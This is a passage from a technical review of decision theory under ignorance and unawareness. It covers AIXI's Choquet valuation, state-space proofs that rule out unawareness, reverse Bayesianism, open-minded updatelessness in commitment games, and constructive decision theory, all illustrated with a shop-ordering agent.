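| Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | Not tested |
| Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.4 |

Caution sacrifices little reward in dangerous worlds and much more in safe ones. But the comparison is weak evidence about realizability, because the Bayesian agent that did so badly had a poor prior that still included the true, risky world at 1%. In another test, the experimenters told the infra-Bayesian agent only a range for each arm's chance of giving a reward. The agent would never switch arms, even if the other arm kept giving more reward, because past results don't predict future ones if an adversary may be setting the odds. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only small problems without changing states, and its regret can keep growing at a steady rate.

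### Ignorance inside AIXI

AIXI also has hypotheses that are silent on some matters. Some of the programs in its mixture stop producing predictions at some point, and no algorithm can weed them all out. The probabilities that the mixture $\nu$ gives to the possible continuations of a history $x$ can therefore add up to less than the probability of $x$ itself:

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa)\ge0$$

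Theorists have often interpreted this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. To value a non-negative payoff $f$, they use the Choquet integral,

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty\nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

which adds up, over every level $b$, the probability that $\nu$ guarantees to a payoff of at least $b$.

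Suppose the shop agent asks the manager and will earn either 90 or 10. One hypothesis, with weight 0.8, predicts that the two are equally likely. The other, with weight 0.2, makes no prediction. A payoff of at least 10 is certain, and $\nu$ gives probability 0.4 to a payoff of 90, so the integral is $10+80\times0.4=42$. Giving all the missing probability to the worse payoff produces the same result, $0.4\times90+0.6\times10=42$. In general, the integral equals the lowest expected payoff among all probability distributions that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does, so it is another worst-case rule over a set. If the missing probability were instead treated as the probability of death, with a payoff of zero, asking would be worth 40. If the agent ignored the second hypothesis and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, asking would be worth 50.

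Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual way of valuing rewards is itself a Choquet integral if rewards are never negative and can be zero. The worst that can follow silence is then zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. When zero is not a possible reward, interpreting silence as death and interpreting it as ignorance give different values. In one of their examples, an agent can choose a reward of 1 or 2 at each step. Choosing 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives, and the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If ending means death, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3. An agent that plans for the worst case therefore chooses the action that may end it, because the theorist's list of possible rewards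 leaves out zero.

The Choquet integral lets AIXI pursue a wide range of utility functions besides a sum of rewards. For many of them, an algorithm can approximate the value from below. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

### A fixed list of actions

As with AIXI, the theorist gives all these agents their list of actions. Even the chance of surprise $\xi(a)$ is defined only for actions the agent already knows about, so an agent that has never thought of asking the manager has no value of $\xi$ for that action. Esponda and Pouzo leave open how to extend their theory to players who don't know which strategies are available to them.

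## Models of an agent that has not conceived of some possibilities

A shop agent that has never thought of asking its manager has no belief about asking. Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone facing a risk can list the possibilities and give each a probability. Someone facing ambiguity can list them but struggles to give them probabilities, and someone unaware of a possibility does not have it on her list.

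Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, imagine a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers releasing a moth or continuing to uproot the plants by hand, and is unsure only whether the moth will eat the cactus. Her decision table lacks a column for the possibility that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, and a row for using a chemical that targets the cactus. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take the possibility into account in the decision at hand, without further evidence or reflection. Their definition of unawareness therefore covers momentary lapses as well as ideas the agent has never met. This makes it suitable for language models. A model placing an order, for example, has almost certainly read about people asking their managers, but may not think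 of doing so itself.

### A proof that one set of states is not enough

The standard model of knowledge starts with a set of states $\Omega$. An event $E$ is a set of states, namely those in which some statement is true, and $\neg E$ is the set of all the others. If $P(\omega)$ is the set of states the agent considers possible when the true state is $\omega$, then the agent knows $E$ in the states

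$$K(E)=\{\omega\in\Omega : P(\omega)\subseteq E\}$$

An agent that is merely uncertain usually knows that it is. The shop agent, for example, knows that it doesn't know whether demand will be high. But if it has never thought of a possibility, it doesn't know whether the possibility is real, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know. Some economists hoped to represent unawareness using only these two kinds of ignorance together.

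Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong. A dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and a cat howls if a strange dog gets in. One night there is silence, and Holmes concludes that nobody has broken in. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three cases possible. He doesn't know that a man has broken in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, so he seems unaware of that possibility. This happens only in the state where neither a man nor a strange dog has got in, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "there is no intruder". But in every state, Watson knows that he doesn't know there is no intruder, so he counts as aware of that event. The model therefore describes a man who is unaware of a human intruder but aware that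 he is unaware of one, which makes no sense.

Dekel and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Let $U(E)$ be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of $E$. They leave $U$ undefined and require only three things of it:

- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$ and doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$, so $U(E)\subseteq\neg K(E)\cap\neg K\neg K(E)$.
- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows that it is unaware of $E$ in particular, so $K(U(E))=\varnothing$.
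- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of it, so $U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))$.

The standard model adds necessitation, $K(\Omega)=\Omega$, which means that the agent knows anything that is true in every state. Together these give

$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq\neg K\neg K(U(E))=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing$$

Applied to the shop agent, the steps are:

1. Suppose the agent is unaware of the possibility of asking. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of being unaware of it.
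2. By plausibility, it doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of asking.
3. By KU introspection, "the agent doesn't know that it is unaware of asking" is true in every state.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows this, which contradicts step 2.

The agent therefore can't be unaware of asking, or of anything else.

If a model drops necessitation but keeps monotonicity, an unaware agent can't know anything. Monotonicity, which theorists usually also assume, means that if $E$ implies $F$, an agent that knows $E$ also knows $F$. Every event implies $\Omega$, so an agent that knew any event would also know $\Omega$, which an unaware agent doesn't.

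A theorist who gives up monotonicity as well can construct an agent that is unaware of some things and knows others. Dekel and colleagues rule out these constructions with a weaker assumption, that an agent which is aware of $E$ at least knows obvious truths about it, such as "$E$ implies $E$". In a model with a single set of states, all obvious truths are the same event, $\Omega$, so an agent that knows one of them knows them all. An agent that is unaware of $E$ doesn't know $\Omega$, and an agent that doesn't know $\Omega$ is unaware of every event $F$:

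$$U(E)\subseteq\neg K(\Omega)\subseteq U(F)$$

An agent that is unaware of anything is then unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two assumptions. The first is that the theorist and the agent describe the world with the same states. The theorist's states specify whether the manager knows the demand, but the states in the agent's mind should leave this out if the agent has never thought about it. The second is that an agent treats two statements alike if they are true in exactly the same states. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives a counterexample to the second assumption. One statement is that it either is or isn't raining. The other is a mathematical theorem, that all vector spaces have bases if the axiom of choice holds. Both are true in every state, but someone who has never heard of set theory won't treat them alike.

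Some theorists reject the conclusion. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that a single set of states can represent at least two of them. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that an agent with genuine unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the model. This objection to the first proof is reasonable, since it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to know a truth about something it has never thought of. The last proof is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that agents know obvious truths about things they *are* aware of. Rathke proposes a revised version of necessitation that he says avoids the result. Any theorist who keeps a single set of states must give up at least one of the assumptions above.

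### One set of states for each vocabulary

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) keeps the three requirements on unawareness but replaces the single set of states with many sets, one for each vocabulary. In the shop example, each state in the richest set, $S_{DM}$, specifies whether demand is high and whether the manager knows the demand, so the set has four states. States in $S_D$ specify only whether demand is high, and states in $S_M$ specify only whether the manager knows, so each of these sets has two states. $S_\varnothing$ has a single state, which specifies neither. Projections map states in richer sets to states in poorer ones by dropping whatever the poorer set can't express. For example, the state (high, manager knows) in $S_{DM}$ projects to (high) in $S_D$.

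An event consists of some states from one set, plus every state in a richer set that projects to one of them. "The manager knows the demand" therefore contains one state from $S_M$ and two from $S_{DM}$. Its negation contains the other state from $S_M$ and the other two from $S_{DM}$. The states of $S_D$ belong to neither event, since they don't describe the manager.

The states an agent considers possible, $\Pi(\omega)$, can lie in a poorer set than the true state. If demand is high and the manager knows it, but the agent has never thought about what the manager knows, then

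$$\Pi(\text{high, manager knows})=\{\text{high},\text{low}\}\subset S_D$$

The agent knows an event if $\Pi(\omega)$ lies inside it. The agent is unaware of an event if it doesn't know the event and doesn't know that it doesn't know the event.

| | "Demand is high" | "The manager knows the demand" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent know it? | No | No |
| Does the agent know that it doesn't know? | Yes | No |
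| The agent is | Uncertain | Unaware |

The earlier proof now fails at step 4. "The agent doesn't know that it is unaware of $E$" is true in every state that can express $E$, but the agent considers only states that can't express $E$. The agent therefore doesn't know this statement, though it still knows everything that is true in every state of every set.

The model also distinguishes the theorist's view, which uses all four sets of states, from the agent's subjective model, which contains only $S_D$ and $S_\varnothing$. Schipper contrasts this with an older approach by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, which uses one set of states and adds a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. In that approach, agents have "implicit" knowledge of things they have never thought about, which Schipper compares to Isaac Newton knowing the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

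Different agents can also be unaware of different things. Suppose a firm's shares are worth 100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might lower their value by 20, and the buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by 20. The owner knows that the buyer hasn't thought of the lawsuit, and the buyer knows that the owner hasn't thought of the innovation. At a price of 100, both expect to gain from a sale, and each assumes that the other thinks the shares are worth 100. If they only had different information, the owner might wonder what the buyer knew. Well-known theorems rule out such speculative trade between rational agents who are never certain of anything false, provided their rationality is common knowledge. Heifetz and colleagues show that such trade becomes possible when the agents can be unaware of something.

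Like a diagram that a theorist draws for an agent, this model covers only gaps that the theorist has already thought of.

### A sign of unawareness in choices

An agent that is unaware of an event makes different choices from one that assigns the event a probability of zero. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if a manager knows the demand and another pays 1 if the manager doesn't. An agent that is certain the manager doesn't know will value the second ticket at 1. Schipper (2011) shows in *Preference-Based Unawareness* that for an unaware agent both events are null, so its preferences ignore what it would receive in either case.

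An experimenter couldn't use those tickets as a test, though, because describing them would bring the question to the agent's attention. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, notes that options raise the same problem, since nobody can choose between two phones while unaware of either. He also proves that one can't tell from a ranking of options alone whether the agent is aware of all of them, because any consistent ranking fits both cases.

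Piermont therefore looks at how agents plan. His example is Hal, whose mother will buy him a phone in six months and wants instructions today. Hal may not know which phone he will prefer, because prices could change. He can then leave a contingent plan, which specifies which phone to buy at each set of prices. But he may also suspect that he will hear of a better phone by then. No instruction he writes today can cover that phone, because he cannot yet name it.

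Suppose the shop agent will see a perfectly accurate forecast next week. It can wait and order then, or it can give the supplier a plan now, with a large order if the forecast is high and a small one if it is low. The plan earns $(100+20)/2=60$ on average. If the agent is sure that these are its only options, waiting also earns 60, so it has no reason to pay for the chance to wait. But if it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will think of an option that earns 50 more by next week, waiting is worth $0.1\times 50=5$ more than any plan it can write now.

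Piermont proves that if the number of states is finite, an agent that is aware of everything can always find a plan it would accept. He concludes that an agent that would rather pay to wait than accept any plan is unaware of something and suspects as much. Uncertainty alone, however complicated, can't produce this preference. He also suggests a way to test for the preference without revealing any options to the agent. The experimenter asks the agent to write its own plan and name the payment it would need to commit to it, then draws an amount at random. If the drawn amount is at least what the agent named, the agent is paid the drawn amount and has to follow the plan. An agent that doesn't want to wait will name zero.

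The proof assumes that the agent can describe everything it might learn and can write a plan of any length without effort. A real system might refuse to commit because the full plan would be too long or because it doesn't trust the supplier to follow it. A more serious problem for the shop example is that the test detects only agents that suspect their list of options is incomplete. An agent that has never thought of asking and believes its list is complete will accept a plan, just as an agent whose list really is complete would.

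Other agents may also have reasons to keep an option hidden. In a second example, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program, and he plans to use either C++ or Java. In some circumstances another language, Haskell, would be better for both of them. But she doesn't mention it, because Hal might then realise how much else he hasn't explored, decide that his own projects are more promising, and turn down the job.

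### Probabilities after a discovery

Once the agent thinks of something new, it must assign probabilities to it. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) give a rule for part of this problem. They first construct the agent's states from the options and outcomes it knows about. A state specifies which outcome each option would produce. In the shop example, "demand is high" is the state in which a large order earns 100 and a small order earns 20.

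With two options and two outcomes, there are four conceivable states. Discovering a third outcome adds five new states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third option instead splits each of the four original states in two, for a total of eight. In this model, the agent's list of options partly determines what it can be uncertain about.

Let $\pi$ be the agent's probabilities before it discovers a new outcome and $\pi^*$ its probabilities afterwards. For any two old states $s$ and $s'$ that the agent considered possible, the rule is

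$$\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi^*(s')}=\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi(s')}$$

Suppose the shop agent gives probability 0.5 each to high and low demand. It then realises that the supplier might go bankrupt and deliver nothing, and gives this a probability of 0.2. The two old states remain equally likely and share the other 0.8, so each now has 0.4. If the agent later learns that the supplier will not go bankrupt, Bayes's rule returns both to 0.5. Karni and Vierø call their rule reverse Bayesianism because it scales down the probabilities of the old states when new ones are added, whereas ordinary updating rules states out and scales up the rest.

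They derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and the discovery does not change how it ranks lotteries with known probabilities or any two options that differ only in the old states. They apply the same rule when an agent learns that something it had ruled out is possible, where Bayes's rule is no help. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not realising that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. They could have imagined that the bowls would spread the disease, but they gave this zero probability.

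When the agent discovers an option, each old state splits into a group of new ones, and the rule applies to those groups. When the shop agent thinks of asking the manager, "demand is high" splits into one state in which the manager's answer would be right and one in which it would be wrong, and "demand is low" splits in the same way. The rule requires the two groups to remain equally likely, but it doesn't determine how likely the manager is to be right. Asking and following the answer could therefore be worth anything from −20 to 50, so the agent still has no basis for deciding whether to ask.

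Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine the probability of anything new, and reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. This is true, but a Bayesian agent chooses its starting probabilities only once, whereas an agent whose awareness keeps growing needs new ones after every discovery.

### When the discovery is itself evidence

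Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratio rule fails in general, because a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed. Einstein's proposal of special relativity gave physicists a new reason to think that it doesn't. In an everyday example, you see your partner, who was supposedly working late, enter your best friend's house, and you become convinced that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. You now think an affair is less likely relative to an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both.

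The rule can also fail when a discovery only divides up the old possibilities. Suppose the shop agent realises that there may be a street festival next week. It thinks a festival has a probability of 0.3 and would make high demand 90% likely, while without one high and low demand would still be equally likely. The probability of high demand is then

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=0.62$$

The agent used to consider high and low demand equally likely. It now considers high demand about 1.6 times as likely as low demand because it has thought of a possible festival, even though it hasn't learned whether there will be one.

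A defender of the rule could say that "they are having an affair" means something different once surprise parties are among the possibilities, so its old probability no longer matters. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and the rule would then constrain everyday beliefs very little. A defender could also say that the agent's earlier beliefs were flawed because it had overlooked evidence it already had. Steele and Stefánsson accept this but point out that the agent discovers the flaw only by becoming more aware. They also allow that the rule may be correct in the restricted setting for which Karni and Vierø proved it.

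Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, note that the philosopher Anna Mahtani also argued in 2021 that the ratio rule can't hold in general. Her objection doesn't apply when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones. But an agent must first judge whether that is the case, and the rule can't help it do so.

### Suspecting that something is missing

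KU introspection prevents an agent from knowing that it is unaware of a particular thing, but the agent can still suspect that there is something it hasn't thought of. Piermont represents this with a logic that can quantify over objects. In that logic, an agent can believe "there is something I am unaware of" but not "I am unaware of quantum computers".

Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn to recognise situations where such surprises are likely. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight it absorbs. Even its supporters admit that current science can't predict all the consequences of using it worldwide. A trained system might similarly learn that unfamiliar tasks tend to involve things it hasn't considered.

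A simple way to represent the suspicion is to add a catch-all state, "something I haven't thought of". Steele and Stefánsson discuss a model of this kind before developing one they prefer. Suppose the shop agent gives 0.45 each to high and low demand and 0.1 to the catch-all. If the agent later realizes that the supplier could go bankrupt and gives this a probability of 0.04, it can lower the catch-all to 0.06 and leave the probabilities of high and low demand unchanged.

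The difficulty is that the agent needs a utility for the catch-all before it can choose. If a large order is worth $u_L$ in the catch-all state and a small order is worth $u_S$, their expected utilities are

$$27+0.1u_L\qquad\text{and}\qquad 18+0.1u_S$$

The large order is better unless $u_S$ exceeds $u_L$ by more than 90. To know whether it does, the agent would have to compare the results of two orders in circumstances it can't describe.

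Halpern and colleagues' model of an agent that values surprises has the same problem. The agent also needs a rule, $\tau$, for revising its estimates of how likely each action is to produce a surprise. With such a rule, an agent that asks the manager for months without a surprise could come to expect none. But Halpern and colleagues leave the rule open, so the model doesn't determine how long the agent should keep looking. They note that the model parallels 2017 work by Karni and Vierø on agents that are aware of their own unawareness.

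### Commitments made too early

Unawareness is especially dangerous for an agent that makes binding commitments. Macé and colleagues worry about a commitment race between advanced AI systems. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and whoever first throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. AI systems that can predict one another may similarly benefit from committing early, before they have thought of everything that matters.

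They study a version in which a predictor moves first but already knows how its opponent, Alice, will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor dares if it foresees that Alice will swerve in response, and swerves if it foresees that she will dare whatever it does. A "crazy" predictor always dares.

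Let $p$ be the probability that the predictor is crazy. If Alice always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected utility is $-10p$. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor will dare and she gets −1. So swerving is better if $p$ is above 1/10.

| Alice's response when the predictor dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility if $p=1/20$ | Expected utility if $p=1/5$ |
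|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An agent that reconsidered after the predictor dared would always swerve, since −1 is better than −10, and normal predictors would take advantage of this. An updateless agent avoids the problem by following the plan that looked best at the start. If $p$ is 1/20, that plan is to dare.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to always daring and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Instead it dares, and the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her. Macé and colleagues call her closed-minded if she ignores this discovery and sticks to her plan. They reject this response because her plan was best only among the possibilities she had thought of, and those left out an important one. Sticking to the plan may also be impossible, since an agent can discover that an action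 it has committed to is unavailable.

They propose two open-minded alternatives. In the *ex-ante optimal* version, the agent uses everything it is now aware of to work out what probabilities it should have had at the start, then follows the plan that would have been best under those probabilities. If Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of 1/5, she now swerves.

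A normal predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1, although the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old plan.

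An agent that follows the *unexploitable* version also revises its plan after a discovery, except when doing so would make it exploitable. So Alice keeps daring. This gets her 0 against normal predictors, but she crashes into crazy ones, even though she now knows that they may exist. With $p=1/5$, refusing to be exploited lowers her average payoff by 1. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can in general be both optimal by the agent's revised probabilities and unexploitable, and they prefer the first version. If Alice really believes that $p$ is 1/5, it is reasonable for her to lose 1 to normal predictors to avoid crashes in which she would lose 10.

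The argument depends heavily on $p$, and theories of awareness growth don't supply numbers of this kind. Reverse Bayesianism can't determine $p$, because Alice had only one hypothesis about the predictor before the discovery and so has no probability ratios to preserve. If she treated both kinds of predictor as equally likely, $p$ would be 1/2 and she would swerve. Macé and colleagues mention that rule but consider it unrealistic. They suggest she might instead think about how potential opponents came to reason as they do.

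An adversary could also exploit the way Alice sets $p$. If she tends to overestimate the probability of any danger that has just occurred to her, a normal predictor would benefit from making her think of crazy predictors, even if those were extremely rare. To be open-minded without being easy to manipulate, an agent would have to consider why a possibility had occurred to it at that moment.

Macé and colleagues describe three reasons an open-minded agent might make itself closed-minded. Reconsidering may take too much computation. The agent may fear that future discoveries will lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Or other agents may find a fixed plan easier to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment. This last reason also drives the commitment race, so it could lead agents to adopt the policy that Macé and colleagues consider clearly undesirable.

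The game is highly simplified, with a perfect predictor and only one possible discovery. Macé and colleagues accept that crazy drivers may be unlikely and consider other cases more plausible, such as an opponent whose commitments are based on a view of fairness that the agent has never considered. They leave open how an agent should respond when it discovers a new logical argument or a better principle for setting probabilities, and whether it should be open-minded about its own values.

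### Where new possibilities come from

None of these models explains how an agent comes to think of something new. Heifetz and colleagues give each state a vocabulary, and Karni and Vierø start from the moment of discovery. Macé and colleagues assume that seeing the predictor dare makes Alice think of crazy predictors. They acknowledge that she might have thought of something else, such as that her senses had deceived her and the predictor had swerved. If she had settled on that explanation, she would have had no reason to swerve. Her behaviour therefore depends on which ideas the surprise brings to mind, and the theorist has to supply these.

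The gap matters more for a trained network than for the agents economists usually study. A language model can describe asking a manager, paying for a forecast or phoning a rival shop when someone brings up the subject. Which of these options it considers while placing an order presumably depends on the request's wording, what it has just read and the habits it acquired in training. Under Steele and Stefánsson's definition, it could be aware of the option of asking the manager in one conversation and unaware of it in the next, even with the same weights and the same manager.

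## Theories that derive the agent's options and states from its choices

Theories of unawareness let an agent have a smaller vocabulary than the theorist, but the theorist still has to list everything the agent might have missed. Some decision theorists instead start with the agent's choices and look for the states, outcomes and options that would make sense of them. This is more ambitious than the theorems about robust agents, which recover an agent's probabilities only once the theorist has named the variables. It is also more ambitious than Savage's theorem, where the theorist supplies the states and outcomes and the agent's choices determine only the probabilities and utilities.

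### Choosing between programs

People rarely encounter decision problems as tables of states and outcomes. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe an investor who hears that a broker recommends a stock and must decide whether to buy it, buy another or do nothing. An analyst translates this problem into states and outcomes, usually without discussing the translation, and the investor may translate it differently.

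Blume and colleagues therefore replace the table with a small programming language. It has a finite list of primitive tests, which are statements such as "demand is high", and a finite list of primitive choices, such as "place the large order". Tests can be negated or joined with "and". If $t$ is a test and $a$ and $b$ are choices, then

$$\text{if } t \text{ then } a \text{ else } b$$

is also a choice. These programs are the only things the agent has preferences over. The agent also has a theory, which is a set of tests it takes to be true whatever happens. An atom is a complete list of which primitive tests are true and which are false. Once we know the atom, every program comes down to a single primitive choice.

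The main axiom is called cancellation. Take two lists of programs, $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Suppose that in every atom the agent's theory allows, both lists lead to the same primitive choices, each the same number of times. Then, with $\succeq$ for "is at least as good as",

$$a_i\succeq b_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n-1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b_n\succeq a_n$$

An agent that maximises expected utility always satisfies this. The two lists have the same total expected utility, so if the first list does at least as well in every place but the last, it can't also do better in the last. In the shop, take these four programs:

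| Program | Demand is high | Demand is low |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$: always order large | Large | Large |
| $a_2$: always order small | Small | Small |
| $b_1$: large if demand is high, else small | Large | Small |
| $b_2$: small if demand is high, else large | Small | Large |

In either column, each pair of programs produces one large order and one small one. So if the agent likes $a_1$ at least as much as $b_1$, cancellation requires it to like $b_2$ at least as much as $a_2$. Both comparisons are about whether to place a large order when demand is low, and under the axiom the answer can't depend on what the agent would do when demand is high. Cancellation also implies that preferences are transitive, and that the agent is indifferent between any two programs that its theory makes equivalent.

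Blume and colleagues prove that an agent which can compare all the programs satisfies cancellation exactly when someone can find a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of outcomes, probabilities $p$, utilities $u$, and an interpretation $\rho$ that turns each program into a function from states to outcomes, such that

$$a\succeq b\iff\sum_{s\in S}p(s)\,u\big(\rho(a)(s)\big)\ \ge\ \sum_{s\in S}p(s)\,u\big(\rho(b)(s)\big)$$

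None of these objects appears in the original description of the problem. The interpretation also has to respect the agent's theory, and the atoms that the theory allows can always serve as the states.

If the agent can't compare some programs, a stronger version of the axiom yields a set of probability-utility pairs instead of a single pair. The agent then prefers one program to another only if it has higher expected utility under every pair. Keeping a single utility function may require extra states that specify how the agent would settle the comparisons it has left open, so the derived states can include facts about the agent's own unsettled preferences.

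### One operation, two descriptions

The programs are strings of symbols, so two descriptions of the same thing can be different options. Blume and colleagues use this to explain an experiment published by McNeil and colleagues in 1982, in which participants chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants were told that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years, while for radiation the figures are 100, 77 and 22. Others saw the same figures as deaths, such as 10 deaths during surgery and none during radiation. Among participants who saw survival figures, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who saw deaths.

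Let $t_1$ be the test that the survival figures are true, and $t_2$ the test that the mortality figures are true. Someone who sees the survival figures compares "if $t_1$ then surgery else $a$" with "if $t_1$ then radiation else $a$", where $a$ is any fallback. Someone who sees the mortality figures compares the same programs with $t_2$ in place of $t_1$. If a patient's theory doesn't include the fact that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, cancellation allows her to prefer surgery in one comparison and radiation in the other. One derived model that fits her has two states, each with probability 1/2:

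| State | Utility of surgery | Utility of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival figures true, mortality figures false | 1 | 0 |
| Mortality figures true, survival figures false | 0 | 1 |

Surgery is better by 1/2 in the first comparison, and radiation is better by 1/2 in the second. The patient maximises expected utility, but neither state in her model could occur. If her theory included the equivalence, it would rule out both states, and she would have to choose the same treatment either way.

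The derived model doesn't establish that she missed the equivalence, though. A patient who knows that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, but finds deaths more upsetting to read about, could make the same choices, and by the theorem the derived model would contain the same impossible states.

Some equivalences are much harder to spot. "$t_1$ and $t_2$ are both true, or $t_3$ is" is logically the same as "it is not the case that $t_1$ and $t_3$ are both false or that $t_2$ and $t_3$ are both false", but few people would notice. Blume and colleagues extend their theorems to agents that miss logical equivalences, by letting compound tests be true or false independently of their parts. Such an agent may even have states in which a test and its negation are both true. This flexibility reduces predictive power, because cancellation restricts choices only where the agent's theory makes two lists match.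 An agent that may treat every rewording as a new question can do almost anything without violating cancellation.

### Beliefs that the choices leave open

Even without any missed equivalences, the same choices can fit many different beliefs. Suppose an agent ranks four programs from best to worst: be paid, be paid if demand is high, be paid if demand is low, don't be paid. The agent seems to want money and to think high demand is more likely than low, but any probability of high demand above 1/2 fits this ranking equally well.

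A probability of 0.1 for high demand also fits a preference for being paid only if demand is high over being paid only if demand is low. The theorem lets the theorist choose the outcomes too, so being paid when demand is high can be a different outcome from being paid when demand is low. If the first is worth 90, the second 1 and no payment 0, being paid only if demand is high has an expected utility of 9, and being paid only if demand is low has 0.9. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes. They also prove a version in which the outcomes are fixed in advance, for example as sums of money, but it needs further axioms and options that involve chance.

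### Keeping options open

An older approach looks at what an agent will give up to keep its options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied an agent that chooses a menu now and will choose something from it later. If the agent knows exactly what it will want, a menu with that item on it is as good as any longer one. An agent that would rather have both steak and salad available than either alone must be unsure which it will want. Under mild axioms, Kreps showed, the agent ranks menus as if by

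$$V(x)=\sum_{s\in S}\ \max_{b\in x}U(b,s)$$

where $x$ is a menu and each subjective state $s$ is a set of preferences the agent might turn out to have. The theorist supplies the items but not the states.

Suppose the shop agent has to decide today which of three suppliers to keep under contract, and will pick one of them next month. It simply prefers longer lists, and is indifferent between lists of the same length. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, adapt an example from earlier work in which two quite different sets of states produce this ranking. The numbers are the utilities of each supplier:

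| Supplier | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s'_1$ | $s'_2$ | $s'_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

With either $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ or $s'_1$, $s'_2$ and $s'_3$, keeping one supplier is worth 6, keeping two is worth 8 and keeping all three is worth 9, so no ranking of supplier lists can show which set of states an agent has. But the two agents would behave differently if A turned out to be the best supplier and then went out of business. An agent with the first set would turn to B, and one with the second set would turn to C.

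Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose a broker flips a coin to send each order to B or C. A list with supplier A and this broker is worth 7.5 under either set of states. Now add a second broker who flips a coin between A and B. With the first set of states, the second broker is never better than the best item already on the list, so the longer list is still worth 7.5. With the second set, the second broker is worth 2.5 in state $s'_2$, where both other items are worth 2, so the longer list is worth 8. An agent that strictly prefers the longer list therefore can't have the first set of states.

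Dekel and colleagues prove that the set of possible later preferences is essentially unique as long as each of them obeys expected utility. The main condition for such a representation is that the agent neither gains nor loses from being able to randomise over the items on its menu. They also drop Kreps's assumption that adding items never makes a menu worse, so the agent can want to keep temptations off the menu. In a correction with the same title, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) strengthened the axioms for two more specialised representations.

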